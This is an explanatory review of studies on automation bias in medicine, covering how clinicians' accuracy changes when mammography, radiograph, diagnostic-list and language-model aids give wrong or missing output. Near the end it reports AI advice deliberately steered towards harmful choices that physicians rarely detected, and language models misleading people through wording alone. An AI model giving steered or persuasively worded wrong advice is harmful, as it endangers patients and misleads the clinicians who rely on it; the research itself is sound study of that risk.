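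Clinicians can also miss disease because they raise their threshold for acting when the AI hasn't marked anything. Suppose a radiologist sees a moderately suspicious distortion on a mammogram. Without the software, he would recall the woman to be safe. With it, he waits to see whether it has marked the distortion too. He also knows that his clinic can handle only so many recalls and that the marks are already prompting him to recall more women, so he requires stronger signs before recalling anyone without a mark. This can be sensible, and he may still catch more cancers overall, but he will miss some that he would have caught before.

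The remaining route is explicit diagnostic misuse, in which the radiologist takes the absence of a mark as evidence of health and drops a planned recall. He could notice himself doing this, unlike a gradual rise in his threshold.

There is direct evidence that some readers use a missing mark as a reason not to recall, because the City group's colleagues heard them do so when asking readers to think aloud during about a month of observation. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up experiments, although spoken comments are a poor guide to where someone is looking. The 2008 analysis gives an indirect clue that readers may have cut their search short. Readers could note a feature and rate it as unlikely to be cancer, so if they had mostly seen the unmarked cancers and dismissed them, they should have kept noting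 them with lower ratings. Instead, they noted them less often at any rating. However, some readers may not have bothered to note a feature they had dismissed.

### Where readers look

AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a recent eye-tracking study in the journal *Radiology*. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. On those cases, readers fixed their gaze less often and for less time. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what is probably the same experiment, with ten readers from the British screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The fall in sensitivity is larger than in the City studies, and the gaze data support the idea that readers cut their search short. But if the display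 also gave these cases a low score, some of the misses would be errors of commission, because the readers had a claim from the AI to follow.

Searching less of an image does not always make radiologists less accurate on average. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. Summarising the results in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) report that with AI the radiologists looked longer at lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. A narrower search can be worthwhile when the AI marks most cancers, but radiologists then depend on the AI to find any cancer in the part they skipped.

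Matsumoto and colleagues ran a pilot study in which three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that imitated an AI's marks. Twelve of the X-rays showed a lung nodule or mass but were never given a box. One radiologist found eight of these lesions when reading without the boxes and only two when reading with them. The other two found slightly more with the boxes (eight instead of seven, and seven instead of five).

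The radiologist who missed so many unmarked lesions agreed with the display on about 95% of all the X-rays. By the usual measures, this radiologist also gained the most from the aid. With the boxes, sensitivity over all the lesions rose only from 79% to 81%, but the share of healthy patients correctly cleared rose from 63% to 82%. Averages can therefore make near-total dependence on an aid look like an improvement in skill. The experiment is too small to show how common such readers are, and all three radiologists read with the boxes first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

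### Why the City group rejects "complacency"

The usual explanation for misses like these is complacency, which suggests that people are so content with a machine that they stop checking. Alberdi and colleagues object that this explanation blames the operator for what may be a fault in the tool's design, and that it doesn't fit the readers they studied. Those readers complained that the software distracted them with too many false marks and missed obvious features, yet they missed more unmarked cancers when they used it.

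Someone who distrusts a tool can still rely on it when the evidence is unclear and they have nothing better to use. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow in dense breast tissue may dismiss it partly because the software did not mark it, even though he has a low opinion of the software.

The complaints about false marks are weaker evidence against complacency than they look. False marks are a reason to act less on the software's marks (what Meyer calls compliance), but not to trust the absence of a mark less (reliance). The complaint that the software missed obvious features is stronger evidence, because readers who believed it had a reason to doubt the absence of a mark too.

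Alberdi and colleagues allow that some readers may be complacent, handing over responsibility because they trust the tool more than themselves or because they know that something else is checking, as people often work less hard in a group. But they object to treating complacency as the main cause, since a warning against it would not help a reader who is short of time or has raised his threshold to keep recalls down.

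### Has anyone tested "AI omission trust"?

In August 2026, Karraz and Shahin proposed the name "AI Omission Trust" for taking an AI's silence as reassurance. The idea rests partly on signal detection theory. The more sensitive a clinician believes a detector to be, the more strongly its silence suggests that nothing is there. They conclude that the danger grows as clinicians come to trust a system, so a good record would make its rare misses harder to catch. They add that people under time pressure look for a reason to stop searching, which a clean result gives them.

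Karraz and Shahin say the idea has not been tested as a separate phenomenon. They say researchers would need to show that they can measure it, that they can tell it apart from automation bias and general misplaced trust, and that it predicts harm in different clinical settings.

This behaviour has been studied for two decades, although it has been described as almost entirely overlooked. The City experiments measured how readers handled cancers the software had not marked, and the researchers suggested reassurance as an explanation. The results also cast doubt on trust as the main cause, since the readers who missed cancers criticised the software freely. In the chest X-ray study, one radiologist followed the software both when it marked a finding and when it marked nothing, which looks more like a general habit of deferring than a particular tendency to be misled by missing marks. One reader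 cannot settle that, but a proper test would compare the two kinds of deference in the same people.

### Is an omission error passive?

Clinicians can miss more when the software stays silent than when they have no software. In the City experiment, readers caught 33% of the visible cancers on mammograms the software had left unmarked, compared with 54% without software. The medical students in the prescribing experiment also missed dangerous drugs more often when the software failed to warn them than when they had none. The term "omission" suggests that these clinicians merely went without help, but the software's silence changed their judgement. Errors of omission, like errors of commission, can therefore make a clinician perform worse than he would alone. A radiologist who drops a planned recall because he sees no mark has lost a correct judgement, just as he would if he dropped it because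 he read "benign".

An AI's silence can cause a miss only if the clinician would have caught the problem alone, so the harm depends on how often the two miss the same things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers missed by either the AI or the human readers, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the readers missed. If clinicians shorten their search because the AI has marked nothing, the cancers most at risk of being missed are small ones that a careful reader can find.

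An individual error of omission is harder to trace to the AI than an error of commission, because a blank screen looks the same whether it misled the reader or made no difference. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had already marked. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second missed it too in 32 of 52 cases. The second readers did not also read the mammograms unaided, so it is unclear how many of those 32 cancers they would have missed anyway.

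## What happens to a clinician's judgement when an AI label or score is wrong?

Three experiments published in 2023 measured how a wrong AI label or score affects clinicians' accuracy. In the mammogram experiment, accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right. Accuracy fell by 11 points in the experiment on respiratory failure and rose by 9 points in the one on scans of injured knees. The mammogram result is not directly comparable with the other two because that experiment had no baseline for clinicians working without AI.

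### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI. The researchers had prepared the AI's suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one, 5 one that is very likely to be cancer, and 6 a cancer already proved by biopsy. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, the rating is not a diagnosis but is crucial to deciding what to do next. A woman rated 1 or 2 normally returns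 to routine screening, a 3 usually leads to another scan within months, and a 4 or 5 normally leads to a biopsy.

An incorrect BI-RADS label can harm patients whether it is too low or too high. If the AI labels a mammogram 2 when it should be 4, a radiologist who follows the label sends home a woman who needs a biopsy. Following a 4 that should be a 2 leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong |
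|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* credits this experiment with strong internal validity, partly because every radiologist saw both right and wrong labels. But nobody rated the same mammogram with and without a label, so the two columns compare different mammograms. The right labels probably raised accuracy too, in which case the inexperienced radiologists' 60-point gap would combine the help from right labels with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, the right labels raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

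The wrong labels almost certainly pushed the inexperienced group below its unaided baseline. This group was right about 20% of the time, which is what someone would score by picking at random from categories 1 to 5. Unless the 12 mammograms were so difficult that these radiologists could only guess, the labels made them less accurate. The evidence of harm is weaker for the very experienced group, which was right 45.5% of the time. Good readers might score that low on hard mammograms without any AI, especially if choosing a neighbouring category counts as a mistake.

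Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far radiologists followed labels that were too high. The inexperienced group scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2, so junior readers were the most likely to order tests that a healthy woman didn't need. All these effects may differ in size in a clinic, because the study's labels were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than in real systems, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

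### A model that the researchers biased on purpose

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured how clinicians performed without AI. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and a patient could have more than one.

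The first two cases came without AI, and the next six came with a model's rating for each of the three diseases. Three of those six cases used ratings from a reasonably accurate model, while the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Along with the ratings, half the clinicians saw a heat map of the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model.

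| Clinicians' accuracy | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The clinicians scored 11.3 points below their unaided baseline when they saw the biased ratings (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness might have lowered the later scores, but the same clinicians scored above baseline on the standard model's cases, which also came later.

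The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out. When the model gave pneumonia a high rating, clinicians diagnosed it in patients who did not have it. The task may have made this error easier, because a patient could have several of the diseases at once. A clinician who believed the cause was heart failure could accept the model's rating and diagnose pneumonia as well, without dropping the heart failure diagnosis.

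In this experiment, standard AI ratings raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while biased ratings lowered it by 11.3. If these effects held at any mix of standard and biased ratings, clinicians would do worse with the AI than without it once more than about one case in five had a biased rating. A model that works well for most of a hospital's patients could therefore still do net harm in a ward where most patients are over 80, if its ratings are biased for that age group.

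Jabbour and colleagues designed the heat maps to make the models' bias easy to spot. For the model that was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, the map highlighted features such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with infected lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it. With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy they had lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which rules out a full recovery but not a partial one.

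The heat maps also raised clinicians' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with the standard model, similar to the 2.3 with the biased one. An explanation that works as a safeguard should help much more when the model is wrong than when it is right. Jabbour suggested to the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A heat map shows where a model found something but not what it concluded, and a busy doctor may mistake a bright patch over the ribs for one over the lung behind them.

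Other evidence on heat maps is consistent with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map of the parts of the scan that influenced it. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The mock AI in the mammography experiment also provided a heat map, and its users still followed its mistakes.

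### Better on average, worse where the AI was wrong

In the third experiment, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital studied ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury of the knee. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed the same 200 patients twice, at least 14 days apart, once with a real AI's diagnosis and once without. The researchers decided at random who used the AI first. They showed the clinicians the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, gave them examples of its mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

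Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI assistance. In 833 of the 8,000 aided readings, clinicians who had been wrong alone gave the right answer when the AI was correct. In 132, clinicians who had been right alone gave the wrong answer when the AI was wrong. Those 132 readings make up 45.5% of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI, which the researchers present as evidence of widespread automation bias.

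The 45.5% figure is a poor measure of harm because it depends on how many other mistakes the AI prevented. Without the AI, the clinicians made about 1,000 mistakes. The AI prevented most of these, so the ones it caused were bound to be a large share of the remaining mistakes. If it had prevented fewer, that share would have been lower, but patients would have been worse off.

The researchers' breakdown of the readings allows a fairer test. In the roughly 9% of readings where the AI was wrong, the clinicians were right about 77% of the time without it and 67% with it, although their overall accuracy was far higher with the AI. On the patients the AI misdiagnosed, they gave up about 24% of the correct judgements they would have made without it, compared with 35% in the lung pathology trial and 61% for false alerts among the medical students.

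Some of those losses were ordinary changes of mind. When the AI was wrong, clinicians also changed about 65 readings from wrong to right, so the net loss was about 70 correct readings in 8,000.

The losses were concentrated where the AI was least sure. Its output ran from 0 for an intact ligament to 1 for a rupture, and clinicians did worse with it than alone when the output was between about 0.05 and 0.5. For much of that range, the display gave the AI's confidence as 25%, meaning that the AI had been right in only a quarter of such cases in earlier testing. Because the question was nearly yes-or-no, a diagnosis with 25% confidence was evidence for the opposite answer. Some clinicians still followed the AI's diagnosis, even though the display showed the confidence figure with a warning colour.

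The clinicians did not notice the effect on themselves either. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious. Many probably were, since the clinicians rejected most of them, but they would not have noticed the ones that misled them.

### Hiding the outputs most likely to mislead

The Beijing team proposed that the AI withhold its diagnosis in cases like these, a form of selective prediction. They fitted a statistical model to the clinicians' readings to predict, for each level of the AI's output, how likely the AI was to correct a clinician and how likely it was to mislead one. The two curves crossed at outputs of 0.10 and 0.88. Between those values the AI was more likely to mislead, so the software would hide its diagnosis and leave the clinician to decide alone.

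The rule would have hidden the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 patients. The team estimated its effect by replacing the clinicians' aided answers for those 16 with their unaided ones. Misleading events fell 41.7%, from 132 to 77, while helpful corrections fell slightly, from 833 to 806. Total mistakes fell only 8.6%, from 290 to 265, because hiding an uncertain diagnosis also removes some good advice.

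No clinician has worked under the rule in this study, so these gains are estimates and are probably too high. The team measured the benefit on the same readings it had used to choose the cut-off points. It also assumed that clinicians who see no diagnosis will behave as if they had no AI, but the experiments on breast screening software give reason to doubt this. In the 77 remaining events, the AI was wrong with high confidence, so no rule based on its confidence can catch them.

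Hiding an AI's output may do more harm than good when the AI is much better than its users. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, suppression helped more when the human outperformed the AI, while showing every output worked better when the AI outperformed the human. The Beijing researchers allowed for something like this by setting separate cut-off points for each group of clinicians.

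### What studies of real mistakes add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly used working AI systems that make their own mistakes, and they tend to find that AI corrects more of clinicians' errors than it causes. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to change 1.5% from right to wrong. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100.

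Counts of correct diagnoses that clinicians change to wrong ones after seeing an AI's output may overstate the harm the AI causes. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and residents to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum, then to do so again three months later with an AI's diagnosis. The second time, the clinicians corrected 384 errors but got 46 diagnoses wrong that they had first got right. The AI had disagreed with the clinician's first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33 it had supported the correct answer, so counting all 46 as harm from the AI would overstate the harm more than threefold. Careless slips are a likely reason for the 33, because the clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image.

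Some errors that look induced by AI may also happen without it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. The AI missed six of the 39 cancers, so its label was wrong in 48 readings. The pathologists still found the cancer in 29 of these and missed it in 19. The researchers describe the 19 as errors induced by the AI, but only five were cancers that the pathologist had recognised when working alone.

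Those five misses are still serious, because an undiagnosed cancer of the larynx can delay a patient's treatment by months. The AI had marked all six of its failures as low confidence, and the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway. But in 15 other readings, the AI correctly identified a cancer and the pathologist overruled it in favour of a less serious diagnosis. With this AI, pathologists missed more cancers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Overall, they caught 88.8% of cancers with it and 82.7% without.

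Researchers can also directly measure how often clinicians would have made the AI's mistake anyway, by running the AI without showing its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* did this in a randomised trial with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they could not. So doctors would probably have made most of these errors without the AI, and the 16-point difference could be due to chance.

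In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. The wrong suggestions may have fallen on the harder cases, which could explain the difference.

Clinicians can also be very good at rejecting wrong output. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bone disease. At least five of them disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of these. This figure favours the radiologists because it excludes any case in which most of them accepted a wrong output. It does show that when several readers share a disagreement with an AI, it is worth taking seriously.

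### Does experience protect?

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the label was wrong. RSNA reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, and that Dratsch was surprised that wrong labels affected them at all. The knee experiment shows the effect of experience more clearly because it has a baseline without AI for each group.

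| | Sports medicine experts (9) | Sports medicine trainees (16) | Other orthopaedic specialists (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since residency | 5–10 | 1–3 | 5–10 |
| Accuracy alone | 96.5% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy with AI | 98.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Errors corrected, per person | 4.4 | 15.7 | 36.1 |
| Correct answers lost to a wrong AI, per person | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

The orthopaedic specialists had practised for longer than the trainees, yet they abandoned more correct answers after seeing the AI's. Skill at reading this kind of scan protected against this error but years in medicine did not, so a senior doctor may be as vulnerable as a junior one when working outside their narrow specialty.

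The clinicians whom AI misled most often also gained the most from it. With AI, each orthopaedic specialist changed an average of 4.5 correct answers to wrong ones but corrected 36.1 errors, or about eight corrections for every new error. The experts made about three corrections for every new error. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* similarly argues that, for X-rays of collapsed lungs, the benefit and risk are both concentrated in junior doctors. But emergency medicine specialists in that study also gained 42.6 points on the subtle cases, so senior doctors can benefit too.

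A wrong AI label can lead a radiologist to abandon a confident judgement as well as a doubtful one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without commercial software. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel. After seeing five examples in which the software was right, the radiologists examined its marks first.

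The three inexperienced radiologists rated the harmless features as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up scan 9 times without the software and 21 times with it. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certainly normal ratings to 14, which could be chance, and the three most experienced gave 19 both times. Most of the ratings that rose had been confident ones, so the software did not only influence readers who were unsure. With three people in each group, one unusually independent or suggestible reader could change the pattern, but the pattern matches the mammography results.

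The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. But they also raised more false alarms with it. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although a drop that large could be chance in so small a study. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a missed aneurysm compares with that of a needless scan and months of worry. Many of the radiologists said that sensitivity mattered far more than avoiding false alarms.

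Experienced clinicians may resist wrong advice partly because they resist advice in general. When the ear AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors adopted its answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 of the 100 images, so most of the professors' refusals were mistakes. Without the AI, professors were the most accurate group, at 78.7% against 65.0% for senior residents, but with it they reached 89.7% and the senior residents 93.8%. The scepticism that protects specialists from a poor system keeps them from benefiting fully from a good one, unless they can tell which of its answers to doubt.

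In the larynx study, when the AI failed to recognise a cancer, one head and neck specialist accepted its label of a high-grade precancerous change, which is close to cancer and would still lead to treatment. Another rejected a low-grade label and chose high-grade instead. Two less specialised pathologists accepted labels of low-grade change or normal tissue. All four missed the cancer, but the specialists' mistakes were less dangerous because their diagnoses were closer to the correct one. This hints that specialists may be better at limiting the harm from a wrong label, though four people are too few to establish a rule. A score that counts answers only as right or wrong would miss this difference.

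## Does written advice mislead differently?

A label on a mammogram contains a single claim, but a language model's answer usually contains several, and some can be right while others are wrong. Suppose a man of 50 arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain caused by an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. His doctor describes the case to a language model and gets a three-paragraph answer. The answer correctly describes the case as urgent, lists a heart attack first and a clot in the lungs as the alternative, and explains why his age and symptoms fit, but it omits dissection.

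If the doctor treats him for a heart attack and looks no further, she makes both errors by following a wrong claim (commission) and missing a diagnosis because the aid did not raise it (omission). A researcher who records only her final diagnosis cannot tell which error caused the harm. The aid's written reasons let her check whether the symptoms fit, which a label alone would not, but a well-argued paragraph may also mislead her into thinking that someone has already checked.

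### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for automation bias when using ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources if they chose. Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT's original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

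In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants given flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

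Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the cases were equally hard and the groups did equally well on the three sound ones, the flawed group would have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

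Both groups had AI, so the trial does not show that wrong advice made physicians perform worse than they would have without AI. As with the mammography labels, part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group.

An earlier trial gives a rough idea of how much of the gap was harm. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the 50 participants' median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, on a rubric with the same three elements. If Qazi's physicians would also have scored about 74% without a model, the planted errors lowered their scores on the flawed cases by about 12 points. But the physicians and cases were different, so this is only a guess.

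The physicians in Goh's study had the opposite problem. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without access to it, but physicians with access scored only two points higher. They either failed to get good answers from the model or did not act on them.

Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 physicians and again planted errors in the advice for three of six cases. It tested a safeguard and gave both groups the flawed advice, so it too lacks a baseline for physicians working without AI.

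In another study, a 2026 medRxiv preprint that Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, researchers deliberately steered some AI advice towards harmful choices. They gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies, with the advice attached. Physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was steered towards harm, compared with 2.0% when it was aligned. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

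### Trials with an unaided group

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 novice medical students and, unlike Qazi's trial, included a no-AI comparison. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam with no AI, with reliable AI explanations, or with flawed AI explanations that sounded authoritative. The flawed explanations made students significantly less accurate than students with no AI, while the correct ones brought no significant improvement. The misled students' confidence did not indicate which of their answers were right.

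Other students have gained a great deal from a language model's advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model diagnosed more accurately than students without one, and more accurately than the model alone. Students who only copied the model could at best have matched its accuracy, so this group must have improved on some of its answers.

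Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study of laypeople and physicians. Language-model explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

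This result and the 14-point gap in Qazi's trial could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If physicians gain from good advice and do no worse than they would unaided when it is bad, a trial without an unaided group will show a large drop from good advice to bad, while a trial that compares bad advice with no advice will show no drop. Differences in the cases or the doctors' training could also explain the results.

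### A list without the right answer

An experiment that predates ChatGPT tested what happens when the right diagnosis is missing from an AI's list. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital diagnosed 16 patients from computer-gathered histories. They had two minutes per patient to write down up to three diagnoses. Half the physicians also saw the AI's ten suggested diagnoses. The researchers chose the patients so that the list contained the right diagnosis for only eight of them.

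Physicians were right in 57.4% of cases with the list and 56.3% without it, counting an answer as right if any of their three diagnoses was correct. The two rates are close because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 84.1% of the time, against 72.7% for those who did not, a gain of about ten correct answers. When the right diagnosis was missing, they were right 30.7% of the time, against 38.6%, a loss of about seven. Either difference could be due to chance, since these four percentages each come from 88 answers by 11 people.

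Harada and colleagues use "omission" for rejecting a correct suggestion, which Goddard calls an error of dismissal, so their 14 omissions do not include diagnoses missing from the list. They counted a commission error when every diagnosis a physician wrote was a wrong one from the list, and found 26 in 176 answers. Interns made this error in 25% of their answers and fully trained physicians in 9.4%.

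Some of the 26 were probably coincidences. A follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), reports that 70.2% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the AI's list were on it, compared with 55.1% from physicians who never saw it. Even for the eight patients whose correct diagnosis was missing from the list, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list were on it, about 15 points more than among those who didn't see it.

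The list had the most influence on the diagnoses physicians considered less likely. It raised agreement with the AI by about 10 points for their first diagnosis and nearly 19 points for their third. Most interns said they looked at the list straight after reading the case and then came up with their own ideas, while most of the more senior physicians did the reverse. A doctor who has already taken a third diagnosis from the list has less reason to think of a disease the list omits.

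When a list of ten diagnoses omits the right one, missing that diagnosis resembles missing a cancer that the AI did not mark. But the list also suggests ten wrong diagnoses, and a physician who writes down three of them has followed wrong advice. The trial compared having a list with having none, so its results cannot separate the harm caused by the missing diagnosis from the harm caused by the wrong ones. Researchers could separate them by giving some physicians a list that lacked the right diagnosis but contained only one or two others.

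### One answer, five answers, or an argument

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of written advice. The researchers showed 101 US radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some radiologists had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, as a short answer with one diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

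| Form of advice | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column gives ranges because the results varied with whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when the explanation was correct, but the form of the advice made a much larger difference.

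When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it most often if the advice came as a list, even though considering several diagnoses is a standard guard against settling on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was lower down. However, GPT-4 failed on a different number of cases in each format, and the seven it failed on with the list may have been harder. Spitzer and colleagues also counted every match with the AI as following it, including coincidences.

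Lists have a similar weakness when the advice is about treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose how much fluid to give and what dose of drugs to raise blood pressure. The aid, which was not a language model, used hospital records to rank combinations of the two. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid.

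Physicians who saw several treatment options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, while unaided physicians chose one of the same options 15.6% of the time. Those who saw the options were about as likely to choose one when the advice was poor as when it was good. They picked an optimal treatment in 47.9% of decisions, almost the same as unaided physicians (47.1%). Physicians who saw a single recommendation picked an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although always following the recommendation would have been optimal in only 31.8%.

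Physicians given one recommendation did better than the advice, partly by changing it. When the advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring plan, one step away in fluids or drugs, in 38.8% of decisions. Unaided physicians did so in 25.5%, although the difference could be due to chance. When the advice was good, physicians who received it chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that physicians look at the patient again when they disagree with a recommendation.

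None of the three forms produced a statistically significant change from unaided decisions, so the experiment provides no evidence that flawed advice necessarily makes doctors worse. It also concerned treatment, where a doctor can adjust a dose. A doctor cannot adjust a diagnosis of heart attack towards aortic dissection in the same way, but can still accept the tests a language model recommends while rejecting its diagnosis. A study that records only whether the doctor followed the advice would miss this partial acceptance.

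### Is the fluent writing to blame?

NEJM Clinician uses "fluency trap" for the worry that confident, well-written prose makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing than a label would. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) supports the general idea, finding that language models can lead people to worse decisions through wording alone.

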